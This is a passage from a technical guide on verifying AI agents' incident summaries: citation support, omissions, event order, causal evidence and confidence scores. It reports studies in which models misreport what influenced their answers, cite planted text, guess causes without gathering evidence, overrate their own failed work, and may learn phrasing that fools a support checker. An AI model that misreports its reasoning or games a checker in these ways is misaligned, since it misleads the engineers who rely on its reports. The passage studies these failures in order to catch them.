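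Software, models and people can all decide support, and they suit different claims.

| Method | Suitable use | Evidence of accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Identifiers, times and quotations | Exact for the characters it compares | It ignores meaning |
| Entailment model | A short claim and a short passage | TRUE: 81.9% and 71.5% on two datasets, according to Xie and colleagues | Older models make many errors on harder cases |
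| Model judge | Claims that need several records or some interpretation | GPT-5 mini: 76% agreement with human labels, according to Hirsch and colleagues | It may accept a claim that is slightly too strong |
| Human labels | Difficult claims, and testing the other methods | Kappa of 0.71 between two annotators, according to Hirsch and colleagues | About ten minutes per sentence |

Exact matching can confirm that "10:02" appears in R1. But a rule that only matched key terms would wrongly accept C3, because "connection pool" appears in R3.

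In these tests, the entailment model TRUE had to decide whether one text in a pair followed from the other. Xie and colleagues merged "contradicts" and "neither" into a single "doesn't follow" class. If the original three classes were equally large, always answering "doesn't follow" would score 67%, so TRUE's 71.5% is a poor result. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on the same dataset when it explained its answer first and used a structured format. Both models date from 2023 or earlier.

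Using the same type of entailment model in training and evaluation can also make progress look larger than it is. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, trained Llama 2 13B on its own best answers, selected partly with an entailment model. Citation F1 on the question-answering set ASQA rose from 23.5 after an initial stage to 80.0 after three rounds. But they measured F1 with TRUE, the same type of model that they had used to select the answers. The trained model may have learned phrasing that TRUE classifies as supported even when it isn't, which is a reason to check such gains with human labels.

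The 76% for GPT-5 mini is the share of sentences to which the whole checking procedure gave the same label as the annotators, from a choice of six. Agreement should be higher if the only labels are "supported" and "unsupported". With a sample of 50 sentences, the 95% interval around the 76% is roughly 63% to 86%. The annotators also disagreed with each other at times. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.71 before a third person settled the differences.

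Combining code, a model judge and human review makes sense for incident summaries. Code can first resolve the identifiers and compare times and quotations. A model judge can then read each claim with all its cited records at once and choose between "supported", "contradicted", "not in the records" and "uncertain". People should label a random sample of the claims, including some the judge marked "supported", because reviewing only the failures would not show how many unsupported claims the judge accepts.

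### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

The human labels make it possible to correct the average score. Let

- r be the share of all claims that the judge passes,
- a be the share of supported claims that it passes,
- b be the share of unsupported claims that it passes, and
- t be the true share of supported claims.

The claims that pass are a mixture of supported and unsupported ones, so

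r = ta + (1 − t)b,

which gives

t = (r − b) / (a − b).

Suppose a judge passes 80% of all claims. On the labelled sample, it passed 95% of the supported claims and 40% of the unsupported ones. The true share is then

t = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.73.

Out of 100 claims, about 73 are supported, and the judge passes 69 of those. It also passes 11 of the 27 unsupported claims, so about one in seven of the 80 claims it passes is unsupported. The formula corrects the score for a collection of summaries, but it doesn't show which of the passed claims are unsupported, so it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable.

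The precision of the result depends heavily on the size of the labelled sample. If the 40% came from 50 unsupported claims, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 26% to 54%. The corrected share could then be between 63% and 78%, even if the other two rates were known exactly. The formula also becomes unstable if the judge passes supported and unsupported claims at similar rates, because the denominator approaches zero.

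The labelled claims must resemble the ones in the summaries. Almost any judge will reject a claim paired with an unrelated record, but claims like C3 are much harder to judge, as the earlier experiment with slightly overstated claims showed. Testing a judge only on easy cases will make the estimate of b too low and the corrected score too high.

A strict judge causes the opposite error, making the share of supported claims look too low. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge used by Onweller and colleagues passed 80% of supported claims and 5% of unsupported ones. The 47.7% for GPT-5.4 would then correspond to a true share of 57%. They don't report these two rates, so readers can't calculate the actual correction.

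### Testing whether the model relied on a record

Testing reliance requires running the agent again. The basic method is to remove a record, keep everything else the same and see whether the claim changes. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, give a precise version for questions with a known answer. Adapted to C3, it works as follows:

1. Run the agent with all seven records and confirm that it blames the connection pool, as R3 does.
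2. Remove R3 from a copy of the input and run the agent four more times.
3. Count how many of the four summaries still blame the connection pool.
4. If none or one does, the claim depended on R3. If three or four do, it did not. With two, leave the question open.

The repeated runs are necessary because a model can give different answers to the same input. Testing all seven records this way would take 28 extra runs, so a team might reserve the method for claims with serious consequences.

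Redundant records make the result harder to interpret. If a second alert also gave 10:02 as the start of the errors, removing R1 would leave C1 unchanged even if the agent had read the time from R1. So Zhou and colleagues say their test measures dependence, not what happens inside the model. The team can instead remove both alerts together or change a detail in R1. If R1 gives 10:12 in a test copy and C1 changes to match, the time came from R1.

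The comparison should also cover one claim at a time, because removing almost any record can change something in a whole summary. Faizan and Alharthi found the same with whole answers.

Asking the model what it used is not an adequate substitute for checking the records. Zhou and colleagues gave 11 frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to name any information their answer relied on. They scored the replies by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that a model named and the share of other suggestions that it left out. Random guessing gives 0.50, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

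These were suggestions from a user, which a model may treat differently from log records. Fine-tuning four small open models on statements corrected with the removal test raised their scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training one of these models to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning did not carry over to the final answer, where it still scored 0.50.

Wallat and colleagues planted phrases instead of removing records, and their abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness, their word for reliance. This is the rate, mentioned earlier, at which Command R+ cited a relevant document with a planted phrase, counting only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the answer. It shows how easily a citation moved under those conditions, not what share of ordinary citations lack faithfulness.

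In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a control. They planted four words from the model's answer in another passage, then compared the result with the same run without them. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the article was still available.

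The citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases for previously uncited relevant passages on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and the scoring were different. Khan and Bhuyan included every case, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer. Without any planting, the same words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers, so their appearance is not evidence that the planted text had an effect.

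The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the model cited these passages in 100% of cases, because the researchers had chosen them for having a citation. After planting, it cited them somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like a very high failure rate without the control. Wallat and colleagues report 55% for documents of this kind but no run without the planted phrase, so their figure is difficult to interpret.

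Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, though one agent's moved slightly more often. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so this kind of training probably didn't improve reliance by much.

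## Testing for omissions, wrong order and unproven causes

A summary can mislead a reader even if the cited records support every sentence, as in this version of the payment incident: "Errors began at 10:02 (R1). Version 4.2 went out (R2). Engineers restored the previous version at 10:33 (R4). The errors were gone by 10:41 (R5)." The summary mentions the release after the errors and gives no time for it, so a reader may think that engineers released version 4.2 to fix the outage. The last two sentences suggest that the rollback ended the errors, which no record establishes. The summary also omits R7, the customer's report of a double charge.

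Omissions are the hardest faults to notice. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves no passage to inspect. A support check examines only the claims in the summary, so a test for omissions has to start from the records.

### Listing the required facts before reading the summary

The test needs a list of the facts that any adequate summary of the incident would contain. For the payment incident, the list has five: the onset of the errors, the deployment, the rollback, the recovery and the reported double charge. Then

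coverage = required facts that the summary states correctly / all required facts.

In the original six-claim summary, C1 covers the onset, C2 the deployment, and C4 both the rollback and the recovery, so coverage is 4/5, or 80%. The claim in C5 that there were no double charges contradicts the missing record, R7, so it doesn't cover the fifth fact.

Coverage would also be 80% if the summary had included the double charge and left out the deployment. The percentage is useful for comparing agents over many incidents, but for a single summary the team needs to know which facts are missing.

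The checkers should finish the list before any of them reads the summary, because a fluent account draws attention to the events it contains. Whoever writes the list needs access to all the records. An engineer who worked on the incident knows which events mattered technically, but someone from customer support or the legal team is more likely to insist on including the double charge recorded in R7. The agent that wrote the summary shouldn't write the list, because if it never opened R7, it would leave the double charge out of both.

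Even experts make mistakes in such lists. For *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), annotators listed the facts needed to diagnose each of 754 cloud failures. Two auditors independently reviewed every list, and a third practitioner settled disagreements. This review led to revisions in 9.4% of the lists. The final lists averaged three facts per failure.

A long list of facts can make a test for omissions useless. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, includes a checker that extracted about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of the notes that had no omission, since no real note contains every fact from a consultation. With a calibrated threshold on the same scores, the checker caught 20.9% of notes with an omission and falsely flagged 10.0% of those without one. The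 best of eight other judge designs caught 8.3% and falsely flagged 6.5%. The best method in the study caught only a little over a third of notes with an omission, so a model's verdict that nothing is missing is weak evidence.

Past summaries can suggest what belongs on the list. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) trains a model to predict which sentences of a patient's record clinicians include in their summaries, then flags important sentences that an AI-written summary doesn't cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline of language models. An omission counted if either clinician confirmed it. An organisation could train a similar model on its old postmortems, but the model would also learn from their omissions, and the human summaries in the Google study often left out relevant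 details. An unusual event like the double charge may also have no precedent in the old postmortems.

Karkehabadi and colleagues test coverage without a judge. They replace one fact in the source with alternatives of the same type, keep the summary fixed, and measure how much the probability a model assigns to the summary falls. For example, changing 10:02 to 10:12 in R1 should make "Errors began at 10:02" less likely. They tested the method on 80 matched pairs of summaries, one with the target fact and one without, and warn that the result still depends on wording.

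### Checking the order of events

A summary that puts events in the wrong order can make an effect look like the cause. The records may not be listed in the order the events happened. R1, the alert, is listed before R2, the deployment, but the deployment was at 09:58 and the alert at 10:02. The checker should build a timeline from the stored times and compare it with every "before", "after" and "then" in the summary, and with the order of sentences that give no times.

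The comparison has to allow for clock differences. Suppose that systems A and B record two events at times a and b, and that their clocks could be wrong by at most e₁ and e₂. The first event certainly came first only if

b − a > e₁ + e₂.

The deployment was logged four minutes before the first errors. It did come first if both clocks are accurate to within one minute, but if each could be off by three minutes, the errors may have started before it.

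An event that both systems logged can reveal the difference between their clocks. If the deployment system logged the rollback at 10:33 and the monitoring system logged it at 10:35, the offset is about two minutes, less any delay in logging. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion detection handles time, lists a method that in this way estimates clock errors from reference sources. Another method treats a clock adjustment as a hypothesis and tests it against the evidence. For instance, if a clock dates a reply before the message it answers, the clock must be wrong or have changed. *SoK* (2020), a survey of AI in digital forensics, adds that people may reset a clock by hand, ordinary system processes overwrite timestamps, and attackers forge them.

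Even if the clocks are accurate, a timestamp may not mark the moment a reader assumes. If 10:02 is when the alert fired, and the alert fires only after five minutes of errors, the errors began at 09:57. That is one minute before version 4.2 was deployed, so the new version could not have caused the first errors. A deployment time can also mark either the start or the end of a release. For each time on the list, the checker should note whether it is when the event happened, when it was detected or when the log line was written. Queues can also confuse the order of events, because a payment that a customer started before the release may fail after it.

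The list of records gives no times for R3 and R7. If R3 is a reply to a message about the alert, the engineer wrote it after the alert, but its text doesn't show that this was before the rollback. The ticket's filing time would give only the latest possible time of the charge. The timeline should give a range when the evidence supports nothing more exact, and the summary should not imply an order that the evidence doesn't establish.

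An onset time that falls exactly on a boundary also needs checking. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that an agent's predicted onset times tended to be anchored to boundaries. If an agent searched the logs from 10:00 and reported errors "from 10:00", a search of the preceding hour would show whether the errors had started earlier.

### From a suspected cause to an established one

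C3, "The deployment exhausted the connection pool", was only a suspicion on the day. Three kinds of evidence could have established it:

- **A mechanism.** This is an observed path from the cause to the effect. For C3, it could be a change in version 4.2 that leaves connections open, measurements of a full pool at 10:02, and error messages from requests waiting for a connection.
- **A test or a reversal.** Under the same load, version 4.2 exhausts the pool in a test system and the previous version does not. Removing only the suspect change stops the problem.
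- **Rivals ruled out.** Other explanations make predictions that turn out to be false.

The rollback is a reversal, but it undid too much to establish C3. It removed every change in version 4.2, so the recovery is equally consistent with a different fault in the release. A rollback also usually restarts the service, which could clear a pool that had filled up for some other reason. And traffic may have fallen, or an outside service may have recovered, in the eight minutes before 10:41. The recovery makes the release a stronger suspect without identifying the pool. Several explanations fit the records:

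| Possible cause | Records that fit | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 exhausted the connection pool | R1 to R5 | Pool measurements, and a test of version 4.2 under the same load |
| Version 4.2 had a different fault | R1, R2, R4, R5 | A test of version 4.2 with a much larger pool |
| A surge in traffic overloaded the service, then ended | R1, R5 | Request counts before, during and after the errors |
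| An outside payment service failed, then recovered | R1, R5 | That service's logs |

Restarting version 4.2 without rolling it back would also have helped. If the errors had stopped and not returned, the restart would have been enough to explain the recovery. A team may reasonably refuse to experiment on a live payment service, but the summary should then name the missing evidence.

Scoring the cause by text similarity can miss an error in the mechanism. "A surge in traffic exhausted the connection pool" shares most of its words with C3 but gives a different cause. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) makes this objection and argues that a test must also check the path by which the fault spread.

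### Correct diagnoses with missing evidence

Agents often name the right cause without collecting the evidence for it. To measure how often, Wang and colleagues created faults in two demonstration systems, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket site with 41. They confirmed each fault on real machines and saved the responses of 12 diagnostic tools, so every agent investigated the same failures. Each agent chose its own queries, then named the faulty component and the type of fault.

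The required facts can include alternatives. In one failure, a service had nowhere to send its requests because it was looking for programs with a label that they didn't have. A complete investigation needs

A and [D or (B and C)],

where A is the absence of a destination, B is the label the service looks for, C is the label the programs actually have, and D is a configuration file that contains both labels. For partial credit, an "and" takes the average of its parts and an "or" takes the best alternative. An agent that finds only A and B scores

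[1 + max(0, (1 + 0)/2)] / 2 = 0.75.

In a similar case, the agent saw that a service was looking for "shipping_service" and correctly reported a mismatch, but it never looked up the program's actual label, "shippingservice". The same scoring would suit an incident summary if, for example, either of two records could establish the recovery.

GPT-5 named both the component and the fault correctly in 68% of cases on each system. It did so without collecting all the required facts in 33.1% of all shop cases, nearly half of its correct diagnoses there, and in 29.4% of all train-ticket cases. Qwen3-14B, a small model, more often had the opposite problem. It collected all the required facts but still gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of shop cases and 18.1% of train-ticket cases.

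A strict list could produce such gaps by itself, so the researchers read 100 correct but incomplete runs from three models. In 73, the agent stopped at an error message or event without tracing it to its source. In 22, it guessed the cause while other faults still fitted the evidence. In the other five, the agent reached the cause by a valid route that the list didn't include.

One of the published cases closely resembles C3. An agent saw the response time of a product catalogue rise from about 2 to 4,004 milliseconds and correctly attributed the rise to an artificial delay in the code. This was a guess, because the agent never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

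How the agent organises its work affects how much evidence it collects. With the same model, GLM-5.1, a basic agent loop diagnosed 81% of the shop cases correctly and the coding tool Codex diagnosed 86%, but the basic loop collected complete evidence in 68% of the cases, compared with 83% for Codex. On the train-ticket cases, the basic loop collected complete evidence in 38% and Codex in 81%. Codex used about 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the basic loop on the shop cases and 1.6 times as many on the train-ticket cases.

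The models in the main comparison are no longer the strongest, and each case had a single fault whose evidence was certain to be available. Evidence may be missing in real incidents, so *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go* separates diagnoses that failed because of bad reasoning from those where no chain of evidence could be found in the extracted data. C3 would belong in the second group on the day of the incident.

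### Inspecting evidence and using it

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, ran a related test on database systems, with newer models. They introduced known faults into working data pipelines and derived from each pipeline's structure a path of evidence between the fault and the symptom. If V is the set of items that the agent inspected and P is the accepted path, then

evidence recall = |V ∩ P| / |P|.

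A correct diagnosis earns full credit only if the agent inspected at least half of the accepted path. In the paper's example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table of exchange rates is a day out of date. The accepted path contains that table, the payments converted with it and the revenue table built from them. An agent that traces all three earns full credit, while one that names the exchange rates after inspecting only one of the three is counted as having made a lucky guess.

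Seven commercial models attempted each of 64 tasks twice. On average, they were right 48% of the time, and about 18% of a model's correct answers lacked enough inspected evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate, at 68.8%, and 14.8% of its correct answers were unsupported. The unsupported rates for single models are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's rate runs from 0% to 26%. The 18% average is not comparable with GPT-5's results on Cloud-OpsBench, where an agent needed all the required facts rather than only half of a path.

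All 75 correct answers without enough evidence came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test. They made up 23% of the correct answers in those cases. In cases where a value was wrong but nothing had visibly failed, all 105 correct answers had enough evidence. An error message often includes the name of the faulty part, so an agent can repeat the name without investigating. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, the researchers withheld the logs and replaced the symptom with a generic description. Lucky guesses fell from 15% of runs to none, but accuracy also fell from 35% to 10%. An incident summary is particularly suspect if its stated cause only repeats the text of an alert.

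An agent may inspect a record without relying on it. Kwok and colleagues ran a small pilot in which they hid evidence from the accepted path just as the agent opened it. The diagnosis changed in only two of the 17 runs that had originally been correct with enough evidence. The agents may have found the same information elsewhere or not needed it. Also, only one path counts towards the score, so in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent could follow a shortest route from symptom to fault and still fall below the threshold. The researchers have designed an expert review of the scores but have so far tried it only with simulated reviewers.

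Training can reduce lucky guesses if it rewards the investigation as well as the answer. Rewarding a 30-billion-parameter model for evidence recall on correct answers cut its unsupported share from 16.3% to 5.4% and raised its accuracy from 29.2% to 36.7%. Training the same model to imitate good investigations raised the unsupported share to 52.1%.

### Keeping rival explanations in the record

An agent that reports only its final diagnosis gives the reader no way to see which alternatives it considered. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, describe a system that stores them:

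1. It proposes two to four explanations and breaks each into claims that it can check.
2. Specialist agents search the measurements and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence.
3. The system adds up support minus contradiction for each explanation, giving more weight to important claims.
4. It ends the case as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. A case counts as resolved only if the best explanation has strong support, no serious conflicts and no missing check that could distinguish it from its rivals.

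The total only ranks the explanations, so a reader shouldn't treat it as a confidence in the diagnosed cause.

Bi and colleagues tested the system on 66 real incidents from a large data centre, alongside a version without these features. GPT-5.4 scored the final diagnoses against accounts by the data centre's engineers, and separately scored the handling of evidence, rivals and uncertainty:

| System | Diagnosis score | Process score | Cases closed | Average time |
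|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustDiag | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62 of 66 | 457 seconds |
| Without the stored justification | 51.0 | 44.0 | 65 of 66 | 316 seconds |

Diagnosis scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points between cases, so chance could explain part of the gain. In a test on ten incidents, removing the competition between explanations slightly raised the diagnosis score, from 53.6 to 55.8. The evidence that competing explanations lead to better diagnoses is therefore weak. Their clearer benefit is that readers can see what the agent considered and what it failed to settle.

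The incident in Case 7 began with a flood of connections, followed by heavy load and slow storage. The simpler version closed the case and gave storage as the cause. JustDiag gave the flood of connections as the most likely cause, which matches the engineers' account, but left the case open. It kept the storage and memory explanations in the record, along with one conflicting finding and the check that was still missing.

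JustDiag did less well on case 6_2. It considered disk writes, ordinary processor load and memory swapping, found no conflicts, and marked the case as resolved in favour of disk writes. In the engineers' account, the cause was a burst of incoming traffic, and the disk activity was probably a side effect. That account may not be perfect either, but the case shows that ruling out every listed alternative establishes little if the list is incomplete. The same could happen with C3. Bi and colleagues warn that their system can miss deployment causes that don't appear in the measurements, so an agent that never received R2 might not consider version 4.2.

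## Obtaining a confidence for each claim

The 0.90 beside C3, "The deployment exhausted the connection pool", could be the probability that the claim is true, that R3 supports it, or that the whole summary is free of error. The summary doesn't specify which, and each has a different probability.

On the day, a careful reader might have put the chance that C3 was true at about 0.4, since the pool seemed the most likely of several causes that fit the records. The investigation's later finding doesn't make 0.4 a mistake, just as a forecast of a 40% chance of rain isn't wrong because it rained. The probability that R3 supports C3 is close to zero, because R3 contains only an engineer's suspicion.

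The probability that the whole summary is free of error can't be higher than 0.80, the confidence of its weakest claim (C6). If errors in the six claims were independent, it would be the product of the six confidences, or 0.60. If no two errors occurred together, it would be 0.53. Errors in a real summary often occur together, because several claims can rest on the same misread record. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that accurate confidence in each step of an agent's run doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole run, because errors in different steps can also occur together. In their tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

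A stated confidence is most useful when it gives the probability that a claim is true, because readers mostly act on whether it is true. The verdict of the support check can appear separately. The prompt should say exactly what the probability refers to, as in "Given R1 to R7, how likely is it that a full investigation would find this claim true?" A team can later score the answers.

There are six main ways to get the number:

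| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a number | The claim and the records | A few words, or one short call | High numbers even for hard cases |
| Reading token probabilities | A model that reveals them | Little or none | Doubt about wording looks like doubt about facts |
| Sampling several summaries | The same records, several runs | One full run per sample | All runs can repeat one error |
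| Asking a separate verifier | A second call or a second model | At least one call per claim | It may share the writer's mistakes |
| Comparing with rival claims | A list of alternatives | One call per alternative | Too high if a plausible rival is missing |
| Training the model to attach scores | The model's weights and labelled text | High once, then very little | It learns any errors in the labels |

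### Asking for a number and reading token probabilities

The method that takes the least compute is to have the model write a confidence number next to each claim. This can work well on easy questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models made only nine and eight errors, so the figure is imprecise.

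Stated confidence was much less useful when a model diagnosed network faults. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on explaining Wi-Fi failures from recorded network traffic. In 71% of 104 cases, the model gave a confidence of exactly 0.95, whether the case was easy or hard. On the same scale as the trivia result, its stated confidence scored 57% at picking out the cases that needed review.

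*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate under all three methods tested. The paper suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it. The scores could still help rank cases, but they needed correction against past results before being read as probabilities.

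The wording of the request also affects the stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its confidence again in different words, once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Depending on the model and the wording, the confidence for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 in either direction. A team should therefore use the same wording every time and store it with the summary, because numbers from different prompts are not comparable.

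Token probabilities avoid the need for a written number. A model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. One approach averages these probabilities over the words of a claim. This mixes doubt about facts with doubt about phrasing, since "Errors began at 10:02" and "The first errors appeared at 10:02" mean the same but can receive different probabilities. A better approach is to ask whether the claim is true and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers:

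P(True) = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)].

This confidence applies to a single judgment rather than to a particular wording, but it can still be far too high. Some commercial models don't provide the probabilities.

### Why repeated summaries can agree on the same error

To use sampling, a team runs the agent several times and counts how many of the other summaries contain the claim. If four out of five do, the claim's agreement score is 0.8. Software or another model has to match claims that mean the same thing but are worded differently. The score can help identify guesses, because they tend to vary from run to run.

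Agreement is misleading if every run relies on the same faulty record. Suppose five runs all treat R6, the query that timed out, as an empty result. All five may then include C5, "No customer was charged twice", giving it an agreement score of 1.0. Adding runs wouldn't help, because the score would approach the probability that this model writes C5 from these records, which can be close to 1 even if C5 is false.

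Suppose that one record in ten is misleading and the model always draws the obvious conclusion from each record. The samples then agree perfectly on every claim, but 10% of the claims are wrong, and taking more samples does not change this.

Models can also share a mistaken belief from training. In the trivia test, all three extra answers repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. Henry and colleagues generated nine candidate diagnoses for each Wi-Fi case, and in three cases with a confirmed failure, all nine found no problem. Adding a diagnosis from a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly improved the results.

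Varying the evidence between runs helps more than rewriting the summary from the same records. One run could repeat the query in R6 with a longer time limit, and another could start from customer tickets, where it would find R7. If runs that used different records still agree on a claim, that is better evidence for it than agreement between runs that used the same records.

### Asking a separate verifier

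A verifier is a model call that judges a claim it did not write. The records it receives determine whether it rates the claim's support or its truth. A verifier that sees only C5 and R6 can judge whether R6 supports C5, while one that can search all seven records can find R7 and judge whether C5 is likely to be true.

A fresh call to the same model doesn't remove overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), researchers had three models attempt tasks and then had the same models review the completed attempts, without access to the test results:

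| Model | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The standard review predicted at least a 70% chance of success for 72% of the failed attempts. An adversarial review, whose prompt tells the reviewer to look for faults, reduced that share to 45%. A verifier for incident summaries should likewise be told explicitly to look for records that contradict the claim, though the experiment suggests that many errors would still receive high scores.

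### PACE-LM and later work on incidents

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, built an early verifier specifically for incidents, using records from a large cloud company. It estimates confidence in a root cause that another model has proposed, and works as follows:

1. It retrieves past incidents that resemble the current one, about 15 on average, with their known causes.
2. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these incidents provide enough evidence to judge the current one, then answers yes or no. The share of yes answers is the evidence score.
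3. GPT-4 analyses the proposed cause against the same past incidents and rates it for truth, grounding and usefulness. The average rating is the diagnosis score.
4. The system converts the two scores into a probability, using a rule that the researchers had fitted to 2,000 incidents with known causes.

PACE-LM includes the evidence score because GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes when past incidents offered little guidance. Across five sets of diagnoses, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct diagnoses) was 0.053 to 0.084 with both scores and 0.156 to 0.219 with the diagnosis score alone. These comparisons show that the evidence score helps, but Zhang and colleagues compared PACE-LM only with reduced versions of itself.

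Low calibration error doesn't show that a method can separate good diagnoses from bad ones. GPT-4's diagnoses were correct 43.4% of the time, so a program that gave each one a confidence of 43.4% would have a calibration error of zero. In a small human evaluation, people rated 86% of the GPT-4 diagnoses with a confidence between 80% and 100% as clearly or very similar to the true cause. This is about twice the overall rate, which is some evidence that the method can separate them, although the two figures use different scoring.

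GPT-4 also supplied most of the reference labels, by rating how similar each diagnosis was to the cause that engineers had recorded. The confidence therefore refers to agreement with the recorded cause, as judged by GPT-4. The three parts of the data add up to 103,308 incidents, but the stated total is 121,308.

Later incident systems have moved away from asking models for a confidence score. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running cloud software. A prototype reported its own confidence, but the number varied between runs of the same case. The final version calculates a label from the share of tool calls that succeeded (R) and the number of other kinds of source that contributed, such as runbooks and similar past incidents. "Very High" requires R = 1 and at least two other kinds of source. "High" requires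 either R = 1, or R of at least 0.6 with at least one other kind of source.

The rule gives the same label for the same evidence, but that label can be high even when the most important call failed. Suppose the payment agent made seven tool calls and only R6 failed. R would be 6/7, or 0.86, and one matching runbook would give the whole report a "High" label, including C5. A successful call may also have searched the wrong place. One engineer described a real case in which ARGUS correctly reported that a program's image could not be downloaded. The root cause was that a cleanup policy had deleted the image in a system ARGUS couldn't reach.

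ARGUS named the right cause in all ten test cases, so the test can't show whether its confidence label predicts mistakes. Of six engineers interviewed, two found the label useful, while three either ignored it under pressure or considered it harmful. Senja and colleagues say the engineers disagreed because the label rates the evidence, while some of them wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right.

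Henry and colleagues also replaced the stated confidence with a score calculated from the validity of the cited evidence, agreement between runs and agreement between models. The score was barely better than chance at predicting which of the ensemble's diagnoses were wrong, partly because unanimous errors raised it. All 104 cases contained a confirmed failure, so the test doesn't show how the score would perform on normal traffic.

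### Comparing a claim with its rivals

A model may give a claim high confidence simply because the prompt contains it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) calls this suggestibility. In the paper's example, a model that knows nothing about a person might give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and, in a separate request, 60% to 1990. These numbers can't both be right, since they add up to more than 100%.

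Their method, DINCO, uses such contradictions to lower the confidence. The model generates alternatives to the claim and rates each one in a separate call. If f is the confidence in the claim and g₁, g₂ and so on are the confidences in its rivals, the corrected value is

f / max(1, f + g₁ + g₂ + …).

For C3, suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to the exhausted pool, 0.70 to a different fault in version 4.2, 0.50 to a surge in traffic and 0.30 to a failed outside service. The total is 2.40, so the corrected confidence is 0.90/2.40 = 0.38. Asking about each cause in a separate call matters here, because a model given all four causes at once can make its numbers add up to 1 without becoming more accurate.

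Some of the rivals in this example may be true together, since a surge in traffic can exhaust a pool. DINCO uses a smaller model to estimate whether two claims contradict or repeat each other, and gives less weight to rivals that overlap. It then averages the corrected confidence with the agreement score from repeated samples.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the method on claims from AI-written biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the reference. The calibration errors were:

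| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) alone | 0.433 | 0.527 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.162 | 0.197 |
| Correction for rivals alone | 0.191 | 0.123 |
| DINCO | 0.076 | 0.172 |

DINCO beat sampling with both models, although for Gemma the correction for rivals did better by itself. The benefit was mainly in calibration, as DINCO was about as good as sampling at scoring true claims above false ones. On trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, DINCO with ten calls had a lower calibration error than sampling with 100 answers, probably because extra samples repeat the same beliefs.

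The models in these tests answered from memory rather than from records they were given, so the gains may differ for incident summaries. Like JustDiag's comparison of explanations, the correction fails if the list of rival causes omits a plausible one.

### Training the model to attach scores

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained models to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. In the version that uses rewards, the model writes a text with scores, and a fact checker compares each sentence with web pages. The reward is higher when the score, divided by 10, is close to the sentence's factual accuracy. For a sentence that is simply true or false, a score of c incurs a penalty of

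−ln(c) if the sentence is true, and −ln(1 − c) if it is false.

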